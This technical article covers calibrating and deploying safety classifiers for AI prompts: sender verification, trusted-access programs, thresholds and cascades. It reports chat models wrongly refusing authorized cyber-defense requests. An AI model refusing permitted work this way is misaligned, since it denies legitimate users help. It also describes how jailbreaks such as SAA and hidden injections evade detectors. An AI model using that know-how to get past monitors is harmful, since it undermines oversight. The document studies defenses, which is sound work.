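When a locksmith and a burglar type the same question, a classifier needs some other fact that differs between them to tell them apart. Better training data or a better model can't replace that fact.

### Why extra information can't raise the Bayes error

Let Z be the extra information, such as the earlier conversation, the model's answer, or whether a company has checked the sender's identity. Let η(x, z) be the probability that a prompt is unsafe given its text x and Z = z. For a given text x, the average of η(x, Z) over everyone who sends it is η(x), because grouping the prompts by Z doesn't change how many are unsafe in total.

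With the text alone, the lowest possible error on x is min(η(x), 1−η(x)). With Z as well, the classifier can decide separately for each value of Z, so the lowest error is the average of min{η(x, Z), 1−η(x, Z)}. The smaller of two numbers never exceeds either of them. Its average therefore can't exceed the average of η(x, Z), which is η(x), or the average of 1−η(x, Z), which is 1−η(x):

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\big[\min\{\eta(x,Z),\,1-\eta(x,Z)\}\,\big|\,x\big] \;\le\; \min\{\eta(x),\,1-\eta(x)\}$$

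The ideal classifier can ignore any information that doesn't help. The two sides are equal when the same decision is best for every value of Z. The argument also works if a miss is treated as worse than a false alarm.

### Ten thousand people who send the same words

Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question about a software vulnerability, and 100 of them mean harm. Suppose also that the company has verified 80% of the legitimate askers as security professionals, but only 5% of those who mean harm.

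| Rule | Harmful senders stopped | Legitimate senders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everyone | 0 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 |
| Block everyone | 100 of 100 | 9,900 of 9,900 |
| Block a random fifth | about 20 of 100 | about 1,980 of 9,900 |
| Block the unverified | 95 of 100 | 1,980 of 9,900 |

The first three rules need only the text. The last two rules block the same number of legitimate senders, but the one that uses verification blocks 95 harmful senders, while the other blocks about 20.

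This improvement doesn't change the Bayes error, which is 1% with or without verification. Of the 2,075 unverified senders, 95 (4.6%) mean harm. Because that is well below half, allowing everyone still produces the fewest errors. The best balanced error rate does fall, from 50% to 12.5%. The number of legitimate senders blocked for each harmful sender stopped also falls, from 99 if the operator blocks everyone to about 21 if it blocks only the unverified.

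### Read the model's answer as well as the prompt

An exchange classifier checks the prompt, then keeps checking the answer alongside the prompt as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares an exchange classifier with Anthropic's older system, which used one classifier for the prompt and another that saw only the answer. Anthropic's researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Red-teamers then looked for attacks that would get detailed answers to at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

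The red-teamers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers (1.9 per 100,000) and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (0.9 per 100,000). Four of the 13 attacks worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

With counts this small, luck could explain the gap. If both systems were equally strong and every query had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time. A later system that also used exchange classifiers had 5 failures in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate. Pooling its results with those of the first exchange classifier lowers the probability that luck would produce such a gap to about 8%. But the red-teamers who attacked the later system had different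 questions and different rewards.

The separate classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. The researchers doubt that this difference matters much, because the original *Constitutional Classifiers* study found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. The size of the classifiers may matter more. The exchange classifier was a larger model than the old answer classifier, and the new system cost about 50% more to run. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using a more capable model rather than from reading the answers alongside the prompts.

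The model's answer can't help the guard classify the lock question if the policy depends on the sender's purpose. The model generates its answer from the text it receives, so it would treat the locksmith and the burglar the same. If the guard already has that text, the answer adds no information about who sent it, and η stays the same.

The answer helps in other cases, such as when a small guard fails to understand a disguised request that a larger model can work out. The larger model's answer may make the request's meaning plainer. Such a guard has the information it needs but lacks the computing power to interpret it, as in Ball and colleagues' theorem about fast filters. The answer also helps if the policy concerns what the assistant gives out, because it shows the operator when the model has already declined a request and there is nothing left to block.

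### What senders say about themselves

Senders often state their purpose in the prompt, but anyone can copy such a statement. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined how chat models responded to 2,390 real requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect computer networks. The models refused requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware. The models refused more often when users said they had authorization.

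These refusals were mistakes, because the students were doing authorized defensive work. In mixed traffic, though, a claim of authorization could be evidence of harm. If 60% of the harmful senders in the example made the claim and 30% of the legitimate ones did, the claim would double the odds of harm from 1:99 to 2:99. Information about the sender is most useful when it is hard for harmful senders to fake.

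### Trusted-access programs

AI companies have begun to check who is sending prompts, mainly in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need many of the same techniques. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that applicants go through government ID and other identity checks, and that OpenAI considers signals such as the health of their devices.

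OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows that the same prompt can get different responses depending on the account's level of access. An ordinary account that asked for a working exploit for a published vulnerability received a warning or a refusal, while an account with trusted access received the code. Trusted access was not enough for a request to run the exploit against a live target. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with stricter access requirements, complied with that request.

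*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how OpenAI reorganized access into two tiers in August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the system-level safeguards. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. Members of both tiers must accept monitoring and restrictions on use, and make legal declarations about their work.

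Anthropic's general models block most cybersecurity work by default, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Since October 2026, the program has had three tiers that block less. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | User limit | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis | None by default | 2 days |
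| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development | 75 | 2 weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized tests of critical infrastructure | 25 | None set |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also supply a legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, an in-house team must show evidence of its organization's security program and its own expertise. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This approval matters because proof of identity doesn't show whether a person may attack a particular server.

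Classifiers still screen requests from verified users. Anthropic prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, in every tier, and warns members that its classifiers may block permitted work.

Checking a user in one field also provides little information about whether to trust them in another. Anthropic's cybersecurity program does not change the company's biology safeguards. *5 ways AI models are getting too risky* mentions a separate trusted-access program at OpenAI for GPT-Rosalind, a model for chemistry, biology and experimental design.

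### Reported effects

OpenAI tested how often its models complete advanced cybersecurity requests, such as how to bypass a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them by default and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Removing the outside safeguards made almost no difference on these requests, because the general model still refused them on its own. OpenAI had to train a different model to accept them. A builder who tells only the guard that a sender is trustworthy may see just as little change, since the protected model has to act on that information too. The test covered only advanced requests, so the figures don't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work.

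Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that partners in Project Glasswing, organizations that secure critical software, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July after Anthropic gave them access to its Claude Mythos model. The count depends on the model's abilities and the partners' effort as well as the looser safeguards, so it doesn't measure how much verification contributed.

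These results correspond to the benefit for legitimate senders in the example. Judging the whole trade-off would also require knowing what share of harmful senders pass the checks (5% in the example). OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

### Objections to checking senders

Many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The vetted programs haven't ended the complaints. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that the companies' limits hinder both legitimate defenders and researchers who study attacks. The security company Cisco Talos argues in *The safety penalty* that each refusal sends an analyst back to manual work, which slows the response to a live attack,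 while attackers face no such delay.

Verified users also give up some privacy. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), specialists in Anthropic's program accept closer monitoring in return for models without the usual filters. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, with some exemptions for organizations, and by default requires human review of automated safety flags. These requirements may be a serious obstacle for a security team whose prompts describe a client's unpatched weaknesses.

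Access is also unequal. Anthropic's program isn't available on its free plan, and individuals can't apply for the two higher tiers, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, raises a broader concern that decisions about who may use the most capable models are quietly moving out of open politics.

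An average can hide this inequality. Suppose three quarters of the legitimate senders in the example work for companies, which have verified 95% of them, and the rest are independent researchers, only 35% of whom have passed the checks. The overall verified share is still 80%, but blocking unverified senders stops 5% of the company employees and 65% of the independent researchers. A builder should therefore measure the false positive rate separately for each group of users.

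Stolen accounts weaken the evidence that verification provides. If account theft raised the share of harmful senders who appear verified from 5% to 25%, the same rule would stop 75 of the 100 instead of 95. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a physical security key, which makes it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password. Members of Anthropic's lowest tier must replace their programs' login keys at least every seven days, and Anthropic will end the use of long-lived keys in that tier on December 15, 2026. These measures don't help if the verified person intends harm.

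### Decide whose judgment applies

Knowing a sender's purpose doesn't settle cases where people agree on the facts but disagree about whether a request is harmful. In those cases, the missing information is whose standard the classifier should apply.

Li and colleagues measured how much that information helps, using the 100 people's ratings of PLURIHARMS prompts. They showed a language model 100 prompts with ratings and had it predict ratings for the other 50. The error is the average difference between the predicted rating and a person's actual rating, on a scale from 0 to 1.

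| Information given to GPT-4.1 besides the prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.263 |
| 100 prompts with average ratings | 0.254 |
| A written summary of the person's values | 0.233 |
| 100 prompts with that person's own ratings | 0.196 |

One person's ratings reduced the error from about 0.26 to 0.20, while average ratings barely changed it. Most of the gain must therefore come from information about the individual rather than from examples of the task. Summaries that GPT-4.1 wrote from each person's ratings helped less, which suggests that they left out much of what the ratings contained.

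SafetyAnalyst, a specialized safety model that scores a prompt from its likely harms and benefits, also improved when fitted to individuals' ratings. Its error was 0.311, compared with 0.361 when fitted to average ratings. GPT-4.1 was more accurate than either version, even without any examples.

An operator can use this approach where the user's own standard should decide, such as in a filter for crude jokes. It makes no sense for prompts about burglary, because the victim bears the harm, not the user. Few users would rate 100 prompts to set up a filter. The results also come from a small set of mostly borderline English prompts and raters in the United States, so they may not hold for other users.

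### Guards can misread what they are given

The ideal classifier ignores irrelevant information, but real guards often don't. Many AI systems look up documents and add them to a prompt before the model answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such documents change the verdicts of five guards (three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models from OpenAI). The team added five related Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful prompts and compared the verdicts with and without them.

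Adding the passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average. The rate ranged from 3% to 24% across guards, with Llama Guard 4 the highest. About 72% of the changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one, and the guards missed more harmful prompts. The passages came from a search based on the prompt, so they contained no information about the sender's purpose. An ideal classifier would therefore have given the same verdicts with or without them.

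When the team repeated the test on 1,569 safe prompts, most of which resembled unsafe ones, about 14% of the verdicts changed. This time two thirds of the changes were corrections, so false positives fell overall. Both results suggest that the passages mainly pushed verdicts towards "safe", perhaps because the guards associate encyclopedia text with harmless content.

The passages must have changed how the guards ranked some prompts, which no single threshold can repair. About 30% of the changed verdicts went from "safe" to "unsafe". A uniform drop in scores could only have caused changes in the other direction, and a lower threshold would have undone them.

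Adding documents also changed the verdicts of guards that checked the model's answers, by 8.4% on average. A single passage caused most of the effect, and even random passages changed many verdicts. The researchers tried two remedies. Having gpt-oss-120B reason for longer reduced changes by only about 0.5 percentage points for prompts and 1.5 for answers. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced changes for three of the five when they checked prompts, but for four of them it increased the share of changes that were for the worse.

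If a classifier is meant to use context, its safe and unsafe training prompts should come with the same kinds of context, so that the presence of context doesn't predict the label. Attaching irrelevant documents to labeled test prompts will then show whether the classifier still reacts to context just because it is there. Comparing recall with and without relevant context, at the same false positive rate, shows whether the context helps separate safe from unsafe prompts or only shifts the scores.

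The system can adjust the guard's output using a verified fact about the sender, without passing that fact to the guard. In the example, 95% of harmful senders and 20% of legitimate ones are unverified, a ratio of 4.75. By Bayes' rule, the system can add log 4.75, or 1.6, to the guard's log-odds for an unverified sender. For a verified sender the ratio is 5% to 80%, so it subtracts log 16, or 2.8. A prompt with log-odds of 2 would then have 3.6 from an unverified sender and −0.8 from a verified one. This way the guard can't misread the fact, and a user can't forge it by typing it into the prompt. The correction is exact only if the guard's log-odds are well calibrated and verification is equally common for every prompt within each class. Verification rates probably differ between subjects, so a builder should estimate the rates for harmful and legitimate senders separately for each subject.

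## Set the threshold and decide what happens to uncertain prompts

Some safe and unsafe prompts will still get the same scores, no matter how good the data, the model and the extra information are. The operator has to choose which errors to accept, and whether to do something other than allow or block prompts near the threshold.

### Weigh the two errors

Let a be the cost of flagging a safe prompt and b the cost of missing an unsafe one. For a prompt with posterior η, flagging has an expected cost of (1−η)a and passing has an expected cost of ηb. Flagging is cheaper when ηb > (1−η)a, which rearranges to

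$$\eta > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Few operators can put a number on the harm from either error, but the rule depends only on the ratio of the two. An operator who would block up to 19 legitimate users to stop one harmful request has b = 19a, so the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%. In the running example, that operator would flag the ambiguous middle group (η = 0.4), while one who treats both errors as equally bad would let it through. The ratio can differ between hazards, since missing a request for a nerve agent is worse than missing a crude insult. A guard that scores each hazard separately can use a different threshold for each.

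The rule applies to η, not to the raw score, so a builder has to calibrate the scores to real traffic first. Otherwise, a guard trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts would flag far too many safe ones.

Some teams weight error rates instead of individual errors. This can be misleading because each rate is a share of its own class, and attacks are rare. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for their Gemini probes by giving the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate on attacks. Even with that weighting, if one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a single miss would add about 1,000 times as much to the weighted total as a single false flag.

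### Set the threshold at a quantile of safe scores

Most teams don't trust their scores as probabilities, so they fix the false positive rate and accept the recall that comes with it. They score a set of safe prompts and set the threshold so that only the permitted share is flagged.

A team can limit false positives on several datasets at once. For the original *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for the prompt and answer classifiers. They kept the one that caught the most attacks while raising the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench's hard negatives.

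Setting the threshold at a quantile gives the intended rate only approximately, because another sample of safe prompts would have given a slightly different threshold. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, used a standard correction on classifiers for phishing and spam email. For a new email, let k be the number of the n safe calibration emails that score at least as high. The system flags the email only if

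$$\frac{1+k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

If the new email is safe and comes from the same source as the other n safe emails, it is equally likely to hold any rank among all n + 1. Its chance of ranking in the top fraction α is therefore at most α. With 2,000 safe emails and a 1% limit, the system flags a new email only if at most 19 of them score at least as high. With a 0.1% limit, the system needs at least 999 safe emails before it can flag anything.

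This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the false positive rate can still exceed the limit if a small set happens to be unrepresentative. With 100 safe emails for calibration and a 1% limit, one classifier's false positive rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points.

Coarse scores distort a threshold more than a small sample does. When asked for the probability that an email was phishing, Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different values. A threshold chosen on validation data to flag 1% of safe emails flagged 4.0% of safe test emails. Temperature scaling didn't help because tied scores stay tied. Chance can't explain the gap, because a true rate of 4% would have produced about 68 false flags among the 1,705 safe validation emails, and the limit allowed only 17. The cutoff probably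 fell inside a large group of tied scores, and the threshold flagged the whole group.

The corrected rule lowered the rate to 0.8% and recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o gave ten different scores, and the only threshold the corrected rule permitted flagged just 0.1% of safe emails, so recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Asking GPT-4o three times with some randomness and averaging the answers produced 105 different scores and raised recall to 73.2%.

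### Most flags are wrong when unsafe prompts are rare

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are unsafe, and its guard has a recall of 82% at a 0.1% false positive rate. These are the rates of the best guard in the earlier bell-curve table, with an AUROC of 0.998. It catches 82 unsafe prompts and flags about 1,000 safe ones, so only 82 of 1,082 flags, or 7.6%, are right. In general, with base rate θ, recall r and false positive rate α, the share of flags that are right is

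$$\text{precision} = \frac{\theta r}{\theta r + (1-\theta)\alpha}$$

A higher threshold improves precision slowly. In the bell-curve model, half the flags would be right only after recall had fallen to about 55%.

The cost rule concerns prompts right at the threshold, so low precision across all flagged prompts doesn't prove that the threshold is too low. In this model, a score exactly at the threshold is about 78 times as common among unsafe prompts as among safe ones. If 1 in 10,000 prompts is unsafe, a prompt with that score has about a 0.8% chance of being unsafe (its η). The threshold therefore suits an operator who considers a miss about 130 times as bad as a false flag. That ratio may be far too low for prompts about weapons of mass destruction, and it is much too high for requests for rude jokes.

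Test sets hide this problem when they contain too many positive cases. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% to 99% for detectors of failed AI-agent runs, but 87% of the test runs had failed. At a 10% false positive rate, one detector's precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. The paper recommends choosing the threshold based on how many flags the staff can handle. In the example, staff who can read 500 flags a day would get about 75 correct flags and 425 false ones.

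Precision also depends on the kind of safe traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold set to catch 80% of attacks. When 2% of cases were attacks, its precision was 11.7% against ordinary safe cases and 3.9% against hard negatives alone.

### How many safe prompts a strict threshold needs

A classifier may flag no safe prompts in a small test and still have a high false positive rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives among n safe prompts is (1−p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A builder who sees none among 6,000 safe prompts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/6,000, or 0.05%. With 200 safe prompts, the upper bound is about 1.5%.

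Measuring the false-flag rate takes many more safe prompts than showing that it is below a given limit. A count of k false flags has a standard deviation of about √k, so the 95% margin of error is about ±1.96/√k of the count. A margin of ±20% therefore requires about 96 false flags. If the classifier flags 0.05% of safe prompts, getting that many takes about 190,000 safe prompts.

If nearly all traffic is safe, the builder can run the guard on real prompts without acting on its results (a shadow deployment) and have people read only the hundred or so prompts it flags, rather than label all 190,000 by hand.

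### Thresholds fail on new traffic

A large sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that read a protected model's internal signals, plus a simple one that measures how unusual the text is. They ran each detector on four open chat models and 12 families of attack.

Most of their detailed results concern MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. The team first set the threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of ordinary instructions. That threshold flagged 12% to 27% of real users' prompts from ToxicChat. The team then reset it to flag 5% of other ToxicChat prompts.

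| Protected model | Real prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Real prompts flagged, new threshold | Attacks caught, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% |

The Dolly set had only 200 prompts, but chance would rarely push a 5% rate above about 9%. Calibrating on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower rate on real prompts than calibrating on Dolly, because curated prompts score lower than real ones. The problem extended beyond MTK and ToxicChat. With thresholds from Dolly, the rate on real WildChat prompts exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

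Recalibration also showed that much of the apparent protection came from flagging too many prompts. On Llama 2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across the 12 families with the Dolly threshold, but only 57.0% after recalibration. At a 1% limit, which is still loose for a busy chatbot, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model.

Averages across attack families hid near-total failures on individual ones. One attack, SAA, wraps a request in a template and adds a string of characters that weakens the model's refusals. On Llama 3, MTK scored SAA prompts well above most safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.918, but caught only 0.2% of them at the recalibrated threshold. On Llama 2, it caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of safe prompts, and every SAA prompt at a threshold that flagged 7.6%. Nearly all the SAA scores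 were in a narrow range just below the higher threshold, so lowering it slightly caught the rest.

The team also changed MTK's reference prompts, recalibrating each time. Replacing 200 malicious ones with SAA-style prompts raised SAA detection on Llama 3 from 0.2% to 100%, while replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts had no effect. The SAA-style prompts also lowered average detection of the other 11 families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. After patching a guard against one attack, a builder should therefore retest it against all the others at the same false positive rate.

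These tests used published attacks that weren't designed to evade the detectors, so an attacker who tried to evade them would probably succeed more often. Tehabsim and colleagues also adapted some of the detectors to models they weren't designed for, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the detectors.

### Decide whether recalibration can help

Prompt-injection detectors show the same weakness. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set thresholds for three of them at the 99th percentile of scores on 399 harmless prompts, so each threshold depended on about four prompts. The detectors flagged 46%, 19% and 13% of 339 other harmless prompts that contained words typical of injections.

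Biswas also tested a general language model as a detector, using the same procedure. It missed 80.5% of the injections hidden in documents to change the task. Yet its AUROC on these documents was 0.909, and it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold for documents would have caught more injections while adding few false alarms. ProtectAI's detector had an AUROC of 0.42 on the same documents, worse than chance, so moving its threshold would not have helped.

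Retraining the same detector can change its best threshold. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained one detector five times with different random starting points, and the best threshold on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. They also tried every threshold on harmless security-related prompts from public collections. None of the detectors they trained combined an F1 of at least 0.95 with a false positive rate of 10% or less on those prompts, which points to poor separation of safe and unsafe prompts rather than a badly placed threshold.

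A threshold calibrated on one kind of hard negative may not work on another. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*, a probe whose threshold was set on harmless prompts with alarming content flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, a threshold that flagged none of 192 safe replies from each of two models flagged 7.8% of one model's safe replies and 35.9% of the other's on new kinds of legitimate task.

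A change in safe traffic multiplies the false positive rate most when the threshold is strict. If 1% of safe traffic is of a new kind and the guard flags all of it, a false positive rate of 0.1% rises to about 1.1%, eleven times the limit, while a rate of 5% rises only to about 6%. When unsafe prompts are rare, nearly all flags are false, so a builder can watch for such changes by counting flags, without labels. If the daily count suddenly triples, either the safe traffic has changed or an attack is under way, and the builder can tell which by reading a sample of the flags. The threshold also needs to be recalibrated after every update to the guard, its instructions or the model it reads.

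### Refuse, allow, answer in part or review

A guard can treat uncertain prompts differently from clear ones, as Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label allows. Refusing all of them is simple, but it penalizes people who write in ways unfamiliar to the guard. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) describes a guard for Bangla prompts that can refuse, allow or mark a prompt for "review". In the tests, no one reviewed the marked prompts, and the user got a fixed refusal or request for clarification. The guard classified 20% of safe prompts as unsafe, but the complete systems turned away 39% to 44% of safe prompts, and 61% to 73% of those in regional dialects. Uncertain prompts probably account for much of the gap between the guard's rate and the complete systems' rates.

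Allowing uncertain prompts shifts the risk to potential victims. This approach suits hazards where a single answer does little damage and the operator can act later, for example by suspending an account after repeated attempts.

A partial answer can be better than either. For the lock question, the assistant might explain how to find a reputable locksmith and what proof of ownership to bring, without describing how to open the lock. Let h be the share of the harm that remains after a partial answer, and g the share of the cost of a refusal that it still imposes on a legitimate user. Its expected cost is

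$$\eta\,h\,b + (1-\eta)\,g\,a$$

At the cut-off, allowing and refusing have the same expected loss, and a partial answer has h + g times that loss. A partial answer is therefore worth giving to borderline prompts only if h + g is less than 1. With h = 0.2, g = 0.3 and a miss 19 times as bad as a false flag, it has the lowest expected loss for η between about 2% and 16%. But if the tenant and the burglar need exactly the same detail, leaving it out withholds as much help from the tenant as from the burglar, so h + g is close to 1 and the partial answer has no advantage.

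Human review is also worthwhile only within a range of η. If a review carries a loss of c and always reaches the right verdict, that range is from c/b to 1 − c/a. With a = 1, b = 19 and c = 0.3, it is from 1.6% to 70%. In the running example, the operator would pass the everyday prompts, review the middle group and flag the top group.

Reviewers don't always judge correctly, though. To judge a question like the one about the lock, they need the rest of the conversation, the account's history or a chance to ask the sender. Few chatbot users would wait for a reviewer, so reviewers mostly see prompts after the chatbot has answered. Review at that point can't undo a harmful answer, but it can lead to action against an account and supply labels for the next round of training.

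### Anthropic's cascade

A stronger classifier can re-examine far more prompts than people can, and fast enough for a live chat. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the main advantage of such a cascade is that the first classifier, which uses less compute, can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it sends suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier instead of refusing them.

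In the production version of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 also evaluates the exchange, and the final log-odds give the probe a weight of 55% and Haiku 45%. Anthropic's researchers ran this system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the escalated exchanges.

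The 0.05% covers all flagged traffic, including any exchanges that really were harmful. It is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly flagged than as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is how Anthropic's summary describes it.

The cascade uses about a fortieth of the computing power of the team's earlier single exchange classifier. In red-teaming, attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for an earlier cascade without a probe. If the two cascades were equally strong, attackers would still find at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts nearly half the time, so the difference is not evidence that the newer cascade is more robust.

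Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, but the two figures come from different measurements.

| Figure | What it measures | Traffic | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Increase in refusals over an unguarded model | 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations | Chemical weapons |
| 0.073% | Refusal rate of a later version of the first-generation design | First week after deployment | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
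| 0.05% | Flag rate of the production cascade | One month of shadow deployment | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

The 0.38% rate is about 19 extra refusals, whereas 0.073% would be about four, a difference too large for chance to explain. Different thresholds probably explain part of the difference. Sharma and colleagues allowed the original classifiers a false-positive rate of up to 5% on single-turn WildChat prompts, while the later study set the newer version of that design to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

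The production cascade's flag rate is about a third lower than 0.073%, not 87% lower. It is slightly higher than the single exchange classifier's 0.038% and the earlier cascade's 0.036%, so the production system's clearest advantage over those two is that it uses less compute.

### When a second classifier removes errors

A second classifier helps only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) calls the corrections rescues and the new errors harms. Suppose the first classifier escalates 1,000 prompts, 200 of which it would have judged wrongly. If the second corrects 120 of those errors but introduces 30, the system makes 90 fewer errors. If it shares most of the first classifier's weaknesses, it might correct only 25 and introduce 30, so the system would use more compute and make five more errors. The first classifier's uncertainty alone is therefore not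 enough to decide which prompts to escalate, because both classifiers may fail on the same ones.

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for Google's probes. The system uses the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high, and sends prompts with scores in between to a Gemini model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Gemini alone. Sending more raised the error again, presumably because Gemini's wrong verdicts then replaced correct ones from the probe. The error bars overlap widely, so the 8% is a rough guide.

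A cascade can also trade false positives for misses without separating safe and harmful prompts any better. If both classifiers rank prompts in the same order and the system flags only what both flag, the result is the same as raising the first one's threshold, so recall falls along with false positives. As with changes to the training data, comparing recall at the same false positive rate shows whether this has happened.

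Adding stages beyond the second rarely helps. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested cascades of general language models on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades improved average accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over the best choice of a single model. Allowing more than two models brought no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the rest.

When errors are very costly, it can be better to skip the cheap first stage, because harmful prompts that it wrongly clears never reach the expensive model. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared a large model with a cascade leading to it and found that, if delays were ignored, the large model alone was generally better once an error cost more than $0.10. Anthropic's researchers reduced the risk of missed attacks in their earlier cascade by setting the first threshold low enough to send the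 vast majority of known attacks to the next stage.

No cascade can determine from the wording alone whether the lock question is safe. A cheap guard should give it an uncertain score and would escalate it every time. Unless the second stage also receives the earlier conversation or a verified fact about the sender, a fixed rule for such questions would give the same result for less money.
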